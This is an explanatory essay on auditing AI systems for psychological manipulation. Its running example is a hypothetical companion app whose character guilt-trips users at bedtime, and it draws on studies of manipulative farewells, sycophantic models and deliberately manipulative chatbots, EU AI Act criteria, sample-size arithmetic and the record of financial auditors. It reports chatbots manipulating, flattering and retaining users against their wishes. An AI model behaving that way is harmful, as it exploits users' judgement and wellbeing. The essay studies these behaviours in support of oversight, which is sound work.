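# Who is qualified to audit AI systems for psychological manipulation

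## What a manipulation audit is

An audit of an AI system for psychological manipulation examines whether the system influences users in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement, how often it does so, and with what effect. Such audits are needed because chatbots that hold long, personal conversations have become widespread. Companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an artificial character, already have hundreds of millions of users, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). A regulator, a corporate customer or the company itself may want an outsider to check such a product, but no established profession trains people for the whole job.

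### The companion app

In a hypothetical companion app, users talk in the evenings with a character that keeps track of their day. The company rents its language model from a larger developer and makes its money from subscriptions and advertising, so it earns more from long conversations than short ones. When a user types that she is going to bed, the character often replies that it had been about to tell her something, or that the nights are lonely without her. Many users then stay a while. Over about a year, the company's engineers kept whichever versions of the app produced longer sessions, though nobody wrote an instruction to keep people from leaving.

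Real apps behave much like this one. De Freitas and colleagues used a language model to play the user in short chats with six popular companion apps, sent a goodbye after four exchanges, and collected 200 replies from each app. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics: complaining that the user is leaving too soon, hinting at something they will miss, saying the character feels neglected, pressing the user with questions, ignoring the goodbye, and describing the character as physically holding the user back. Across five apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

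To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for fifteen minutes with a chatbot they had built and then say goodbye. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the chatbot replied with a neutral farewell, and 98 seconds after it hinted that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity, not enjoyment, accounted for the difference. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued past a manipulative farewell, and in three quarters of them the participant had repeated that they wanted to leave.

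### Where manipulation begins

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, whereas persuasion gives them reasons to weigh. For example, if a user has a job application due at midnight and an app reminds her that two paragraphs are missing, she can consider that and still go to bed.

Deception produces false beliefs, as when the character claims to suffer in her absence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, because true statements can manipulate too. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real crashes, and the character's bedtime news might also be real. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts support. An app that agrees with the user that her friends don't deserve her is sycophantic.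 Whether it also manipulates her depends on the flattery's effect, such as whether she cancels her plans and stays in with the app.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions and found that they are based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, with no consensus on how to combine them. In the companion app, the incentive is fairly clear, but intent, covertness and harm are open to argument, and so is the question of whose weakness the app exploits.

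An audit can start with intent, but the company can truthfully deny that anyone planned the clinging replies. Carroll and colleagues would instead attribute intent to the system if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They concede that there is no agreed way to measure this. *Manipulation and the AI Act (2025)* lists four substitutes, which are the designers' intention, the purpose of the product, the user's own intention and the foreseeable effect. The choice matters here because the replies would count as manipulation if judged by their foreseeable effect, but not if judged by the designers' intention. If the audit dropped intent altogether, a single strange reply would count the same as a repeated pattern. An auditor can at least tell those two apart by testing several hundred goodbyes.

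Covertness is harder to apply here, since the user can read every word of the plea. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) objects that guilt trips are a classic form of manipulation and happen in plain sight. That objection seems to be right in this case. Coercion, on the account Carroll and colleagues cite, leaves a person only one acceptable option, but the user can close the app whenever she likes. Her guilt is neither a reason nor a threat, so the plea is neither persuasion nor coercion. If she chose a possessive character from a menu, she also consented to some possessiveness, though perhaps not to losing sleep.

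An auditor also has to assess harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* counts being kept on a platform against one's wishes as a harm, even when the only loss is an evening's laundry, because such losses add up over years. By that reasoning, an extra minute and a half of chat could be harmful if the user didn't want it, though it sounds trivial and some users would enjoy it. To say that the app harmed someone, an auditor must estimate how that person would have fared without it, for example whether they would have slept, phoned a friend or scrolled through something worse. Carroll and colleagues point out that any such baseline involves value judgements.

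The same reply can affect users differently depending on how vulnerable they are. A plea to stay that one person laughs off may keep a grieving widower or a fourteen-year-old talking for an hour. An auditor who reads only the replies will give the plea the same score in each case.

### Two legal definitions

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative systems outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

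1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

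A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distortion and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts that link as a fifth condition.

The companion app clearly meets the first condition. The engineers' good intentions give the company little protection under the second, because the European Commission reads "purposefully" to include systems that learned manipulative techniques from training data or user feedback without anyone intending it. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. *Recital 29*, the passage of the Act that explains the ban, also settles the legal dispute over covertness, since it covers techniques that people notice but still cannot resist. The third condition requires evidence about people's decisions, but the Commission accepts signs that a technique is likely to distort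 them and does not require proof that it already has.

Significant harm is the hard element to establish. Ninety seconds of chat will not amount to it, but months of broken sleep might, because the recital covers harm that accumulates over time. The Commission tells investigators to consider the harm's severity, duration and reversibility, as well as how many people are affected and how vulnerable they are. Its examples include two companion apps. The first, which illustrates psychological harm under the ban, uses emotional cues that make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to serious harm. The second falls outside the ban because, although human-like and engaging, it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The apps differ largely in what happens to their users, which nobody can establish by reading the apps' replies.

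The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold as high and partly "highly subjective", and there is no precedent yet to clarify it. In early 2026, a year after the prohibitions took effect, the organisation reported that no authority had announced any enforcement under Article 5.

The second definition comes from the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025)*. The Code is a voluntary rulebook, as Gil Gasiola (2025) explains in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, and its safety chapter applies only to developers of models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories must assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The manipulation must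 target a large population or people who make high-stakes decisions, and it can involve persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual.

A developer working under the Code has to estimate what its model can do and tends to do, work out how harm could follow, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it wrote itself. It does not have to find an injured user. Its tests must measure accurately within the test setting (internal validity), and their results must be a fair proxy for behaviour outside it (external validity).

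For the companion app, those duties would fall on the larger developer that supplies the model, if it has signed. It is also doubtful whether a character that talks one lonely person out of going to bed is "targeting" a large population, even if a million people get the same reply. The Code names persuasion among the means of harmful manipulation, while the Commission's Guidelines leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. An auditor who counted persuasive replies under one text would have to sort them again under the other, so whoever commissions the audit has to settle the definition of manipulation first.

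### Audits and their relatives

In an audit, someone other than a system's maker examines it systematically against stated criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion that others can rely on. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is the better word when a product team examines its own product. He also warns that an audit only produces information, which regulators, courts or the public then have to use to hold anyone to account.

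An evaluation tests what an AI system does. For example, an evaluator might send the companion app a thousand goodbyes and count the replies that appeal to guilt. A red team attacks or provokes a system to find its failures. Its members might pose as a heartbroken teenager and push until the app's character begs. One such reply shows that the app can produce it, but not how often ordinary users see anything similar. An audit can use both kinds of evidence, but someone still has to state the criteria and judge the evidence against them.

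A certifier goes further by attesting that a product meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period. Buyers then rely on the certification mark without reading the findings. This requires a broadly accepted standard, which is hard to write while people in the field still disagree about whether a guilt trip counts as manipulation.

Auditors also differ in their relation to the company. A first-party auditor is on its staff. Some internal audit departments have real independence from the product teams, though outsiders can seldom verify how much. A second-party auditor has a stake in the product or a working relationship with its maker, like a school system checking an app it plans to buy or a consultant the company hired to improve the product. A third-party auditor is neither part of the company nor acting as its consultant, though the company may still choose and pay the auditor.

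### Why the auditor is hard to choose

Manipulation depends on both the system and the person it acts on. The Commission therefore tells investigators to ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches, and to look at particular individuals where the messages are highly tailored. To do either, an auditor must know who uses the companion app. In financial and security audits, auditors also use judgement, sometimes a lot of it, but most of their criteria exist before they arrive, and some findings, such as a missing invoice, don't depend on who is looking. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules and bank statements, and a security tester can compare what a firewall lets through with what its owner meant it to let through.

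De Freitas and colleagues had two of their team label the farewells, and the two agreed almost perfectly, with scores of 0.91 or higher for every app on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Trained readers can therefore recognise a guilt appeal, but they have no settled rule for when it becomes manipulation that a regulator should punish or a buyer should refuse.

An auditor also can't wait for users to complain. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed people the same farewells and asked how they would respond to the company. People rated the hint at one more thing to say, which had kept users longest in the earlier experiment, as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But it made them no more inclined to quit the app or warn others. A review of complaints would probably miss the most effective tactic tested.

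That research also shows how far outsiders can get without a company's help. One study collected farewells from the real apps but used a language model to play the user. The other took its measurements of time from paid participants, who talked to the researchers' own chatbot. Neither study examined how the replies affected the apps' regular users.

Anyone appointing an auditor for the companion app therefore has four questions to ask each candidate. Can they do the work, from designing the test conversations to judging how a reply affects a lonely or very young user? Are they independent of the company that makes the app? Can they examine the system, including the instructions and training choices that shaped how it responds when users say goodbye? And can they examine its effects on users, including those who meant to go to bed but kept chatting?

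## The work of the audit and the skills it needs

An audit of the companion app takes seven steps. The auditor sets the criteria, finds the places where the app could manipulate people, measures how often it tries (propensity), measures how far the attempts change what people believe, feel or do (efficacy), looks for lasting effects, judges how severe they are, and writes a conclusion. Researchers have published good examples to follow for the two measuring steps. They have published much less on the later steps, although the EU's test of significant harm depends on them.

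### Fixing the criteria

If the regulator who commissioned the audit has chosen the definition in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the auditor turns it into a codebook, a set of written rules and examples that lets two people read the same reply and reach the same verdict. The auditor has to write the codebook before testing starts, because someone who writes it afterwards can unintentionally choose rules that make the results look tidier.

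Copying a ready-made list of tactics is a beginner's mistake. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro model for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning another group, sowing doubt about the user's own perception, and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around them. They chose the eight with outside experts, for conversations about politics, money and health. On the companion app, the list would catch a character who complains of lonely nights. It would probably miss a character who claims to have one more thing to say before the user goes, which was the most effective farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested. That line makes no threat, and it isn't a false promise if the character then says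 something.

This step needs a lawyer to keep the codebook tied to the text that the regulator will apply. It also needs psychometrics, the craft of building measures and checking that they capture the right thing. For example, De Freitas and colleagues asked people whether a company deserved a lawsuit and whether it was liable. The answers were only weakly related (an internal consistency of 0.28, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), so the team analysed them separately. Someone without the training might have averaged the two into a "legal risk score" with no clear meaning.

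### Finding where manipulation can occur

Goodbyes are only one part of the app for an auditor to examine. Users also see its messages at sign-up, in the character menu, in notifications and when a subscription lapses, and most conversations don't include a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched the logs of two real chatbots and found farewells in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, an old general-purpose chatbot, and 11.5% of 20,810 on Flourish, the wellness app. The share rose above half in the longest conversations.

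Sycophancy, for instance, happens in the middle of a chat. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models for advice and found that the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts about quarrels in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. An AI companion may likewise side with a user who complains about a friend, hours before she says goodnight.

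An interface designer is useful because many of the tricks come from older web design, such as the opt-out button labelled "No, I like paying full price". The auditor also needs someone who understands machine learning and can work out what behaviour the app's instructions, memory and training encourage. In our case the engineers kept whichever versions produced longer sessions, so any behaviour that lengthens a session may have survived, whether or not it involves a farewell. An untrained auditor tends to test the tactic that the last well-known study described, and only in the chat window.

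### Measuring propensity

The auditor measures propensity by sending the app many messages and counting the replies that break the codebook's rules. A scripted user sends fixed lines, which makes two versions of the app easy to compare. A simulated user, played by another language model, can hold a long conversation as a grieving widower or a bored teenager. Either way, the auditor has to repeat each test, because a language model can answer the same message differently every time.

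Repeating a test narrows the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes, but if its true rate were 1.5%, a run of 200 clean replies would still happen about one time in twenty. For an app with a million goodbyes a night, a 1.5% rate would mean 15,000 manipulative replies a night. A careful auditor would therefore report a rate somewhere between zero and 1.5%, rather than zero.

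A manipulation rate measured on simulated users could be more than double the rate with real people, so the auditor needs at least a sample of real conversations to check it against. Akbulut and colleagues ran their test with real people and again with simulated ones, to whom they gave different levels of knowledge and stubbornness. When the researchers instructed the model to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies to real people contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 64.5% of its replies to simulated people. When they gave it a goal but no such instruction, the figures were 8.8% and 22.3%. They attributed the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

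New accounts also have a drawback. De Freitas and colleagues opened a new account or conversation for each test so that nothing carried over from the last one. This kept the experiment clean, but every goodbye they tested came from a user with no history with the app, while the person an auditor worries about most may have talked to the same character every night for six months.

An auditor also needs to check which replies a percentage is based on. Cheng and colleagues gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, and reported that the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. That figure counts only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, of which the median model gave 1,432. Endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies. Both figures are legitimate, but an auditor who presents 47% as the share of all replies makes the models look several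 times worse than they are.

Another language model, the judge, usually then reads the thousands of replies. When Akbulut and colleagues checked theirs, it matched outside experts' verdicts on clear examples 94.8% of the time. On a harder set, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human raters only 57.3% of the time, and the humans confirmed about 70% of the replies it flagged. The team also had specialists label a few of the hard cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the specialists' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below zero with laypeople. The team takes this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. That may be so, but 0.15 is weak agreement from a small sample.

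De Freitas and colleagues' two readers agreed almost perfectly, but their task was narrow. They checked one reply to one goodbye for six tactics. Agreement gets harder as the conversations get longer and the tactics vaguer. It also depends on language, since a line that is affectionate teasing in one language can be a reproach in another. Native speakers therefore need to test the codebook wherever the app has users.

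### Measuring efficacy

Counting manipulative replies doesn't show whether they work. To find out, the auditor needs to run an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of the chatbot, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. This requires skills in experimental psychology.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 and then discussed it with a chatbot for at least five exchanges. The chatbot's hidden goal was to win them over to one side. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics with one group. With another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or make up facts. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.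 Afterwards, everyone rated the policy again and could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group the researchers had invented.

Public policy was the only subject on which the team counted tactics as well as effects, so it offers the best comparison of propensity and efficacy.

| Public policy experiments | Information cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot with instructions to manipulate |
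|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative tactic | none (no chatbot) | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Changed sides, among people who began opposed to the goal | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Hardened their view, among everyone else | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The chatbot instructed to manipulate used the tactics more than three times as often, yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two chatbots on any of the four outcomes. In the other subjects, the instructions did affect some outcomes. They led more people to double down on the investment they already preferred in finance, and to switch to a different food supplement in health. Across subjects, people changed their views less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the chatbot maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information.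 These are only correlations. A chatbot might, for example, appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone.

The experiment does not show that manipulation is harmless. It had no group who talked to a chatbot without a hidden goal, so the difference between cards and chatbots combines the effects of manipulation, ordinary argument and conversation itself. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this when they call their measure "persuasive efficacy". To isolate manipulation in the companion app, the auditor should compare a clinging goodbye with a plain one from the same character.

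De Freitas and colleagues did this in their farewell experiment. Hinting at one more thing added 82 seconds to the average stay, and the other four tactics added between 26 and 47. They then tested the hint again with 1,160 people, varying the length of the chat beforehand, and found that it worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen. Enjoyment averaged about 57 out of 100 with or without the hint. An auditor needs such evidence because the company's own records would show only that people stayed, and the company could say they stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

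The experiment's weakness is that participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to. They had less reason to leave than a real user who is going to bed, but they may also have had less reason to stay, because they had no history with the character. The experiment doesn't show which difference matters more.

Cheng and colleagues ran more realistic tests. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the person in a quarrel whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a flattering or critical reply. In a third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or critical chatbot over eight exchanges. In the imagined quarrels, people who read the flattering reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right than those who read the critical one, and 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the real quarrels, the differences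 were only 25% and 10%. An auditor who tested only imagined quarrels would therefore have overstated the effect on real ones. (The preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covers only two of the three experiments, with 1,604 people.)

Cheng and colleagues also compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral group, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the 25% may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

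Participants also rated the flattering replies as better in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. An auditor who relied on a customer satisfaction survey would therefore have rated the harmful version highest.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors good reason to study participants rather than have software read the transcripts instead. The team, from MIT and Carnegie Mellon, had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask a chatbot an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six groups the chatbot had a hidden aim, harmful in some (such as making the user dependent on it) and benign in others. In half of the groups it had a profile of the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

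The researchers scored every conversation with existing methods for detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Of the nine scores, eight had no significant relation to how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. The researchers then asked four language models to predict each person's final belief rating from the transcript and the initial rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, which Shen and colleagues call moderate but genuine.

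That may be generous. On average, the best predictions missed by 14.3 points and people's beliefs moved by a little under 16, so guessing that nobody's beliefs would change would have been almost as accurate. Such software might help an auditor choose which conversations to study first, but it can't replace an experiment.

Results from one country may not hold in another either. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, for example, they were more likely to sign, donate or otherwise act, though their existing views hardened less. The team pooled the groups for these comparisons, so some of the difference may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions in general. Even so, an auditor who has tested the companion app only on Londoners knows little about how it affects users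 in Mumbai.

### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose that 20% of users stay after the character says a plain goodbye, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 25% when it clings. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two rates, p₁ and p₂, are 0.20 and 0.25. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm (the significance level) to 5% when the goodbyes don't differ. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The first bracket squared is about 7.85. The second is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475, which divided by 0.05² (0.0025) gives 139. Multiplying 139 by 7.85 gives about 1,090 people per group, or 2,180 in all.

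An auditor needs about 4,200 people per group to detect a rise of 2.5 points, roughly four times as many as for a rise of 5 points. If the audit is concerned with recently bereaved users, and one participant in ten is recently bereaved, detecting the five-point rise among them takes about 10,900 participants per group. It makes more sense to recruit recently bereaved people directly.

De Freitas and colleagues had about 200 people per group, which was plenty for the large differences they found. With groups that size, our auditor could reliably detect a rise from 20% only if it reached about 32%. An unskilled auditor might run a test that small, find no significant difference and report that clinging goodbyes have no effect.

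Auditors can also easily make a result look far more certain than it is by treating repeated observations of the same person as independent. If 109 users each say goodbye on ten evenings, the auditor has 1,090 goodbyes from only 109 people, and someone who lingers on Monday will probably linger on Tuesday.

### Looking for lasting effects

None of these experiments followed participants beyond the session, so they leave out most of what a regulator would want to know. The hint's 82 extra seconds would add up to about eight hours a year if they recurred every night. But the hint might stop working after a week, once users learned that the character never has anything interesting to add, or the extra time might turn into a habit of staying up.

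To find out, the auditor could have the company randomly assign consenting users to a clinging or a plain version for two or three months, and periodically ask both groups about their sleep, their mood and how often they see friends. This requires an experimental psychologist who has run long studies and a psychometrician to choose questionnaires that detect gradual change.

People will drop out. If 30% do, the auditor has to start with about 1,560 people per group to finish with 1,090. But a larger starting group doesn't correct for differences between the people who leave and those who stay. If the users who sleep badly because of the app are also the ones who delete it, the clinging version will look safer the longer the study runs. The auditor therefore has to follow up the people who left, which is tedious and costs money.

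Comparing heavy users of a companion app with light users is a shortcut that can mislead an auditor. Heavy users may well be lonelier, but lonely people might also use the app more in the first place. The comparison would then make the app look bad even if it were helping them.

### Judging severity

If the audit finds that clinging goodbyes keep people up, and that the effect lasts, someone has to decide how bad that is. An untrained auditor would probably measure the harm by multiplying the average delay by the number of users, and so miss the people who matter most here. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the group who got the hint stayed for 98 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 109 seconds, so some left almost at once and others stayed for several minutes. In a real app, a clinician would want to know who stays longest. Losing half an hour of sleep is a nuisance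 for most adults, but it could be dangerous for someone with bipolar disorder, in whom it can set off a manic episode.

Experiments can't settle how severe the harm can be, because it would be unethical to cause severe harm to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this, and used invented funds and supplements. Cheng and colleagues steered participants in their live chat towards fairly low-stakes quarrels to limit distress. Shen and colleagues left out self-harm and other extreme topics, and warn that their data may understate what happens when more is at stake. The auditor therefore has to combine evidence of mild effects from experiments with case histories and clinical knowledge. That takes judgement, and how far two clinicians would agree should be tested.

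*Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) offers a vocabulary for this kind of judgement. In the paper, psychological competence is a quality of the AI system, not of the auditor. A competent system responds in a way that suits the user and the situation, and supports accurate reasoning, emotional stability and independent decisions. It doesn't distort people's judgement, reinforce harmful beliefs or make them over-reliant on it.

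They divide the idea into five domains. For the companion app, context sensitivity is whether the character detects that the user is exhausted or grieving. Emotional responsiveness is whether its tone fits her mood. Social cognition covers the signals that make her trust or defer to it, and behavioural influence covers how it steers her choices, including the choice to go to bed. Developmental sensitivity is whether it treats a fourteen-year-old differently from an adult. They suggest assessing these domains with language models as judges before release, panels of human experts during use, and psychological questionnaires over the longer term.

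The paper is conceptual. It reports no data and proposes no benchmark or pass mark, so an auditor can use the five domains as a list of things to ask about but can't use them to fail an app. Its first method also relies on the kind of automated judge that did poorly on Akbulut and colleagues' hard cases. Economides and colleagues accept that only studies with people can establish the real effects, and they present their approach as a supplement to such studies.

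All six authors have posts at the Behavioral AI Institute, a non-profit. Economides also consults for digital mental health and AI companies, Sacher is chief executive of Sacher AI, and three of the others founded or co-founded ventures. They declare no competing financial interests related to the paper. However, they recommend that organisations use such frameworks when buying AI systems, and consultants in the field could benefit if organisations did so.

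### Writing the conclusion

The auditor must conclude as much as the evidence supports and no more. A usable finding might read: "In March, version 4.2 of the app answered between 31% and 44% of English-language goodbyes from new accounts with a guilt appeal or a hint at withheld news." The auditor names the version because the company may change the model next week, and specifies new accounts because no others were tested. A lawyer then compares each finding with the conditions of Article 5 and notes any conditions for which the audit has no evidence.

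An auditor may find no evidence of manipulation because the app is harmless or because the tests were too weak to detect manipulation. An auditor who reports this finding should also state the smallest effect the tests could have detected.

The opposite error is to test so many outcomes that one looks alarming by chance. At the 5% level, an auditor who checks twenty unrelated outcomes in a harmless app should expect about one false alarm. De Freitas and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues guarded against this by preregistering their experiments, meaning they published their analysis plans in advance. Akbulut and colleagues adjusted their main comparisons for the number of tests. They also corrected their results on individual tactics after discovering a mistake in how they had filtered the data. Good teams make such mistakes, so an auditor should keep the data and code in a form that others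 can check.

The table shows which skills each of the seven steps calls for. "Leads" marks a skill without which the step will probably go wrong, and "helps" marks one that the auditor should have available.

| Step | Experimental psychology | Psychometrics | Clinical judgement | Machine learning | Interface design | Law | Local language and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria | helps | leads | helps | | | leads | helps |
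| Find where manipulation could occur | | | helps | leads | leads | | helps |
| Measure propensity | | leads | | leads | | | leads |
| Measure efficacy | leads | helps | | helps | helps | | helps |
| Look for lasting effects | leads | leads | helps | | | | helps |
| Judge severity | | helps | leads | | | helps | helps |
| Write the conclusion | leads | | helps | | | leads | |

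## Financial auditors

An accountant's training covers almost none of the skills in that table. Regulators still turn to the large accounting firms because those firms know how to produce a report that people outside the audited company will rely on. In the EU, they already audit the biggest online platforms every year for compliance with duties that cover deceptive design and users' wellbeing, among other things, so their past audits can be assessed.

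### How a financial audit earns trust

Suppose the company behind the companion app wants a bank loan and reports a yearly profit of €10 million. The bank can't go through the books itself, so it relies on an auditor, who works from the same published accounting standards as the company's managers. If a user pays €120 in December for a year's subscription, the company can count only about €10 as December revenue under those standards. An auditor who finds the full €120 recorded as December revenue can point to the rule the company broke.

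The auditor first decides how large an error would have to be to change the bank's decision, a threshold accountants call materiality. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, here €500,000. The auditor then tests a sample of payments rather than all of them. If 59 payments drawn at random contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all payments are wrong, by the same arithmetic that applied to Flourish's 200 clean goodbyes. Before drawing the sample, a good auditor also checks that the list of payments is complete, because a sample can't reveal errors in payments that someone has removed from the list.

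The auditor records each test in working papers, in enough detail for another experienced auditor to see how the evidence led to the conclusion. A partner in the firm then signs an opinion. Reasonable assurance means the auditor has done enough work to state that the accounts are right in all material respects. Limited assurance requires less work, and the auditor states only that nothing suggests the accounts are wrong. For the companion app, an opinion with reasonable assurance would say "the character does not pressure users to stay", while one with limited assurance would say "we saw no sign that it does". A careless auditor can be sued by the client, and sometimes by investors, and can also be fined or banned.

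These protections failed badly at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit the year before and $27 million from other work for the same client. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars the auditor of a listed company from also selling it certain services:

- bookkeeping, or designing its financial information systems
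- valuations and actuarial work
- running its internal audit
- management or human resources functions
- investment banking, broking or investment advice
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit.

Most other work for an audit client, including tax advice, needs advance approval from the client's audit committee, a group of directors who aren't managers there. The partner in charge and the partner who reviews the audit must both leave it after five years, although the firm can stay. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. By the same logic, someone who had advised the companion app on making its character more engaging could not then audit how the app handles goodbyes.

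The Act also created a public body to inspect the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It visits firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and reads the working papers of selected audits. In 39% of the audits reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had signed without enough evidence to support the opinion. For the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the rate fell from 26% to 20%. A deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, and inspectors pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these deficiencies occurred among experienced auditors applying detailed standards in the field they trained for, and no comparable figure exists for audits of manipulation.

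The PCAOB's own position has been insecure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator that oversees it. The PCAOB survived because the provision was dropped in the Senate, but its chair left that July at the SEC's request.

### Accountants as platform auditors

The nearest real test of accountants as auditors of manipulation comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit each year. The companion app is probably too small to qualify, but the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until the end of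 December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*).

*How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) explains two sets of duties that bear on manipulation. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. Because ChatGPT counts as a search engine, its first auditor will probably treat manipulation as a risk to wellbeing rather than as a prohibited design.

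EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which were published in late 2024. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists the auditors. Deloitte audited Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Zalando, and KPMG audited Amazon, AliExpress and TikTok. EY audited the other ten, including the services of Apple, Meta and Google. (Zornetta counts nine for EY, but the total of 17 implies ten.) X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a small specialist firm.

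The rules for these auditors partly resemble Sarbanes-Oxley. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and must leave after ten years. It must also have expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. But the rules have no equivalent of accounting standards. Zornetta points out that auditors must give reasonable assurance, the more demanding kind, without any official benchmarks for compliance. The platforms themselves supply benchmarks they are audited against. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) highlights some of these as among the more useful disclosures.

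Most of the auditors fell back on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. It provides a method but doesn't define a manipulative interface. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) lists its techniques: inspecting documents and systems, watching staff carry out a procedure, interviewing managers, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure to see whether it works as documented. An auditor could use all five on the companion app and still not know whether its hint of news at bedtime keeps users awake.

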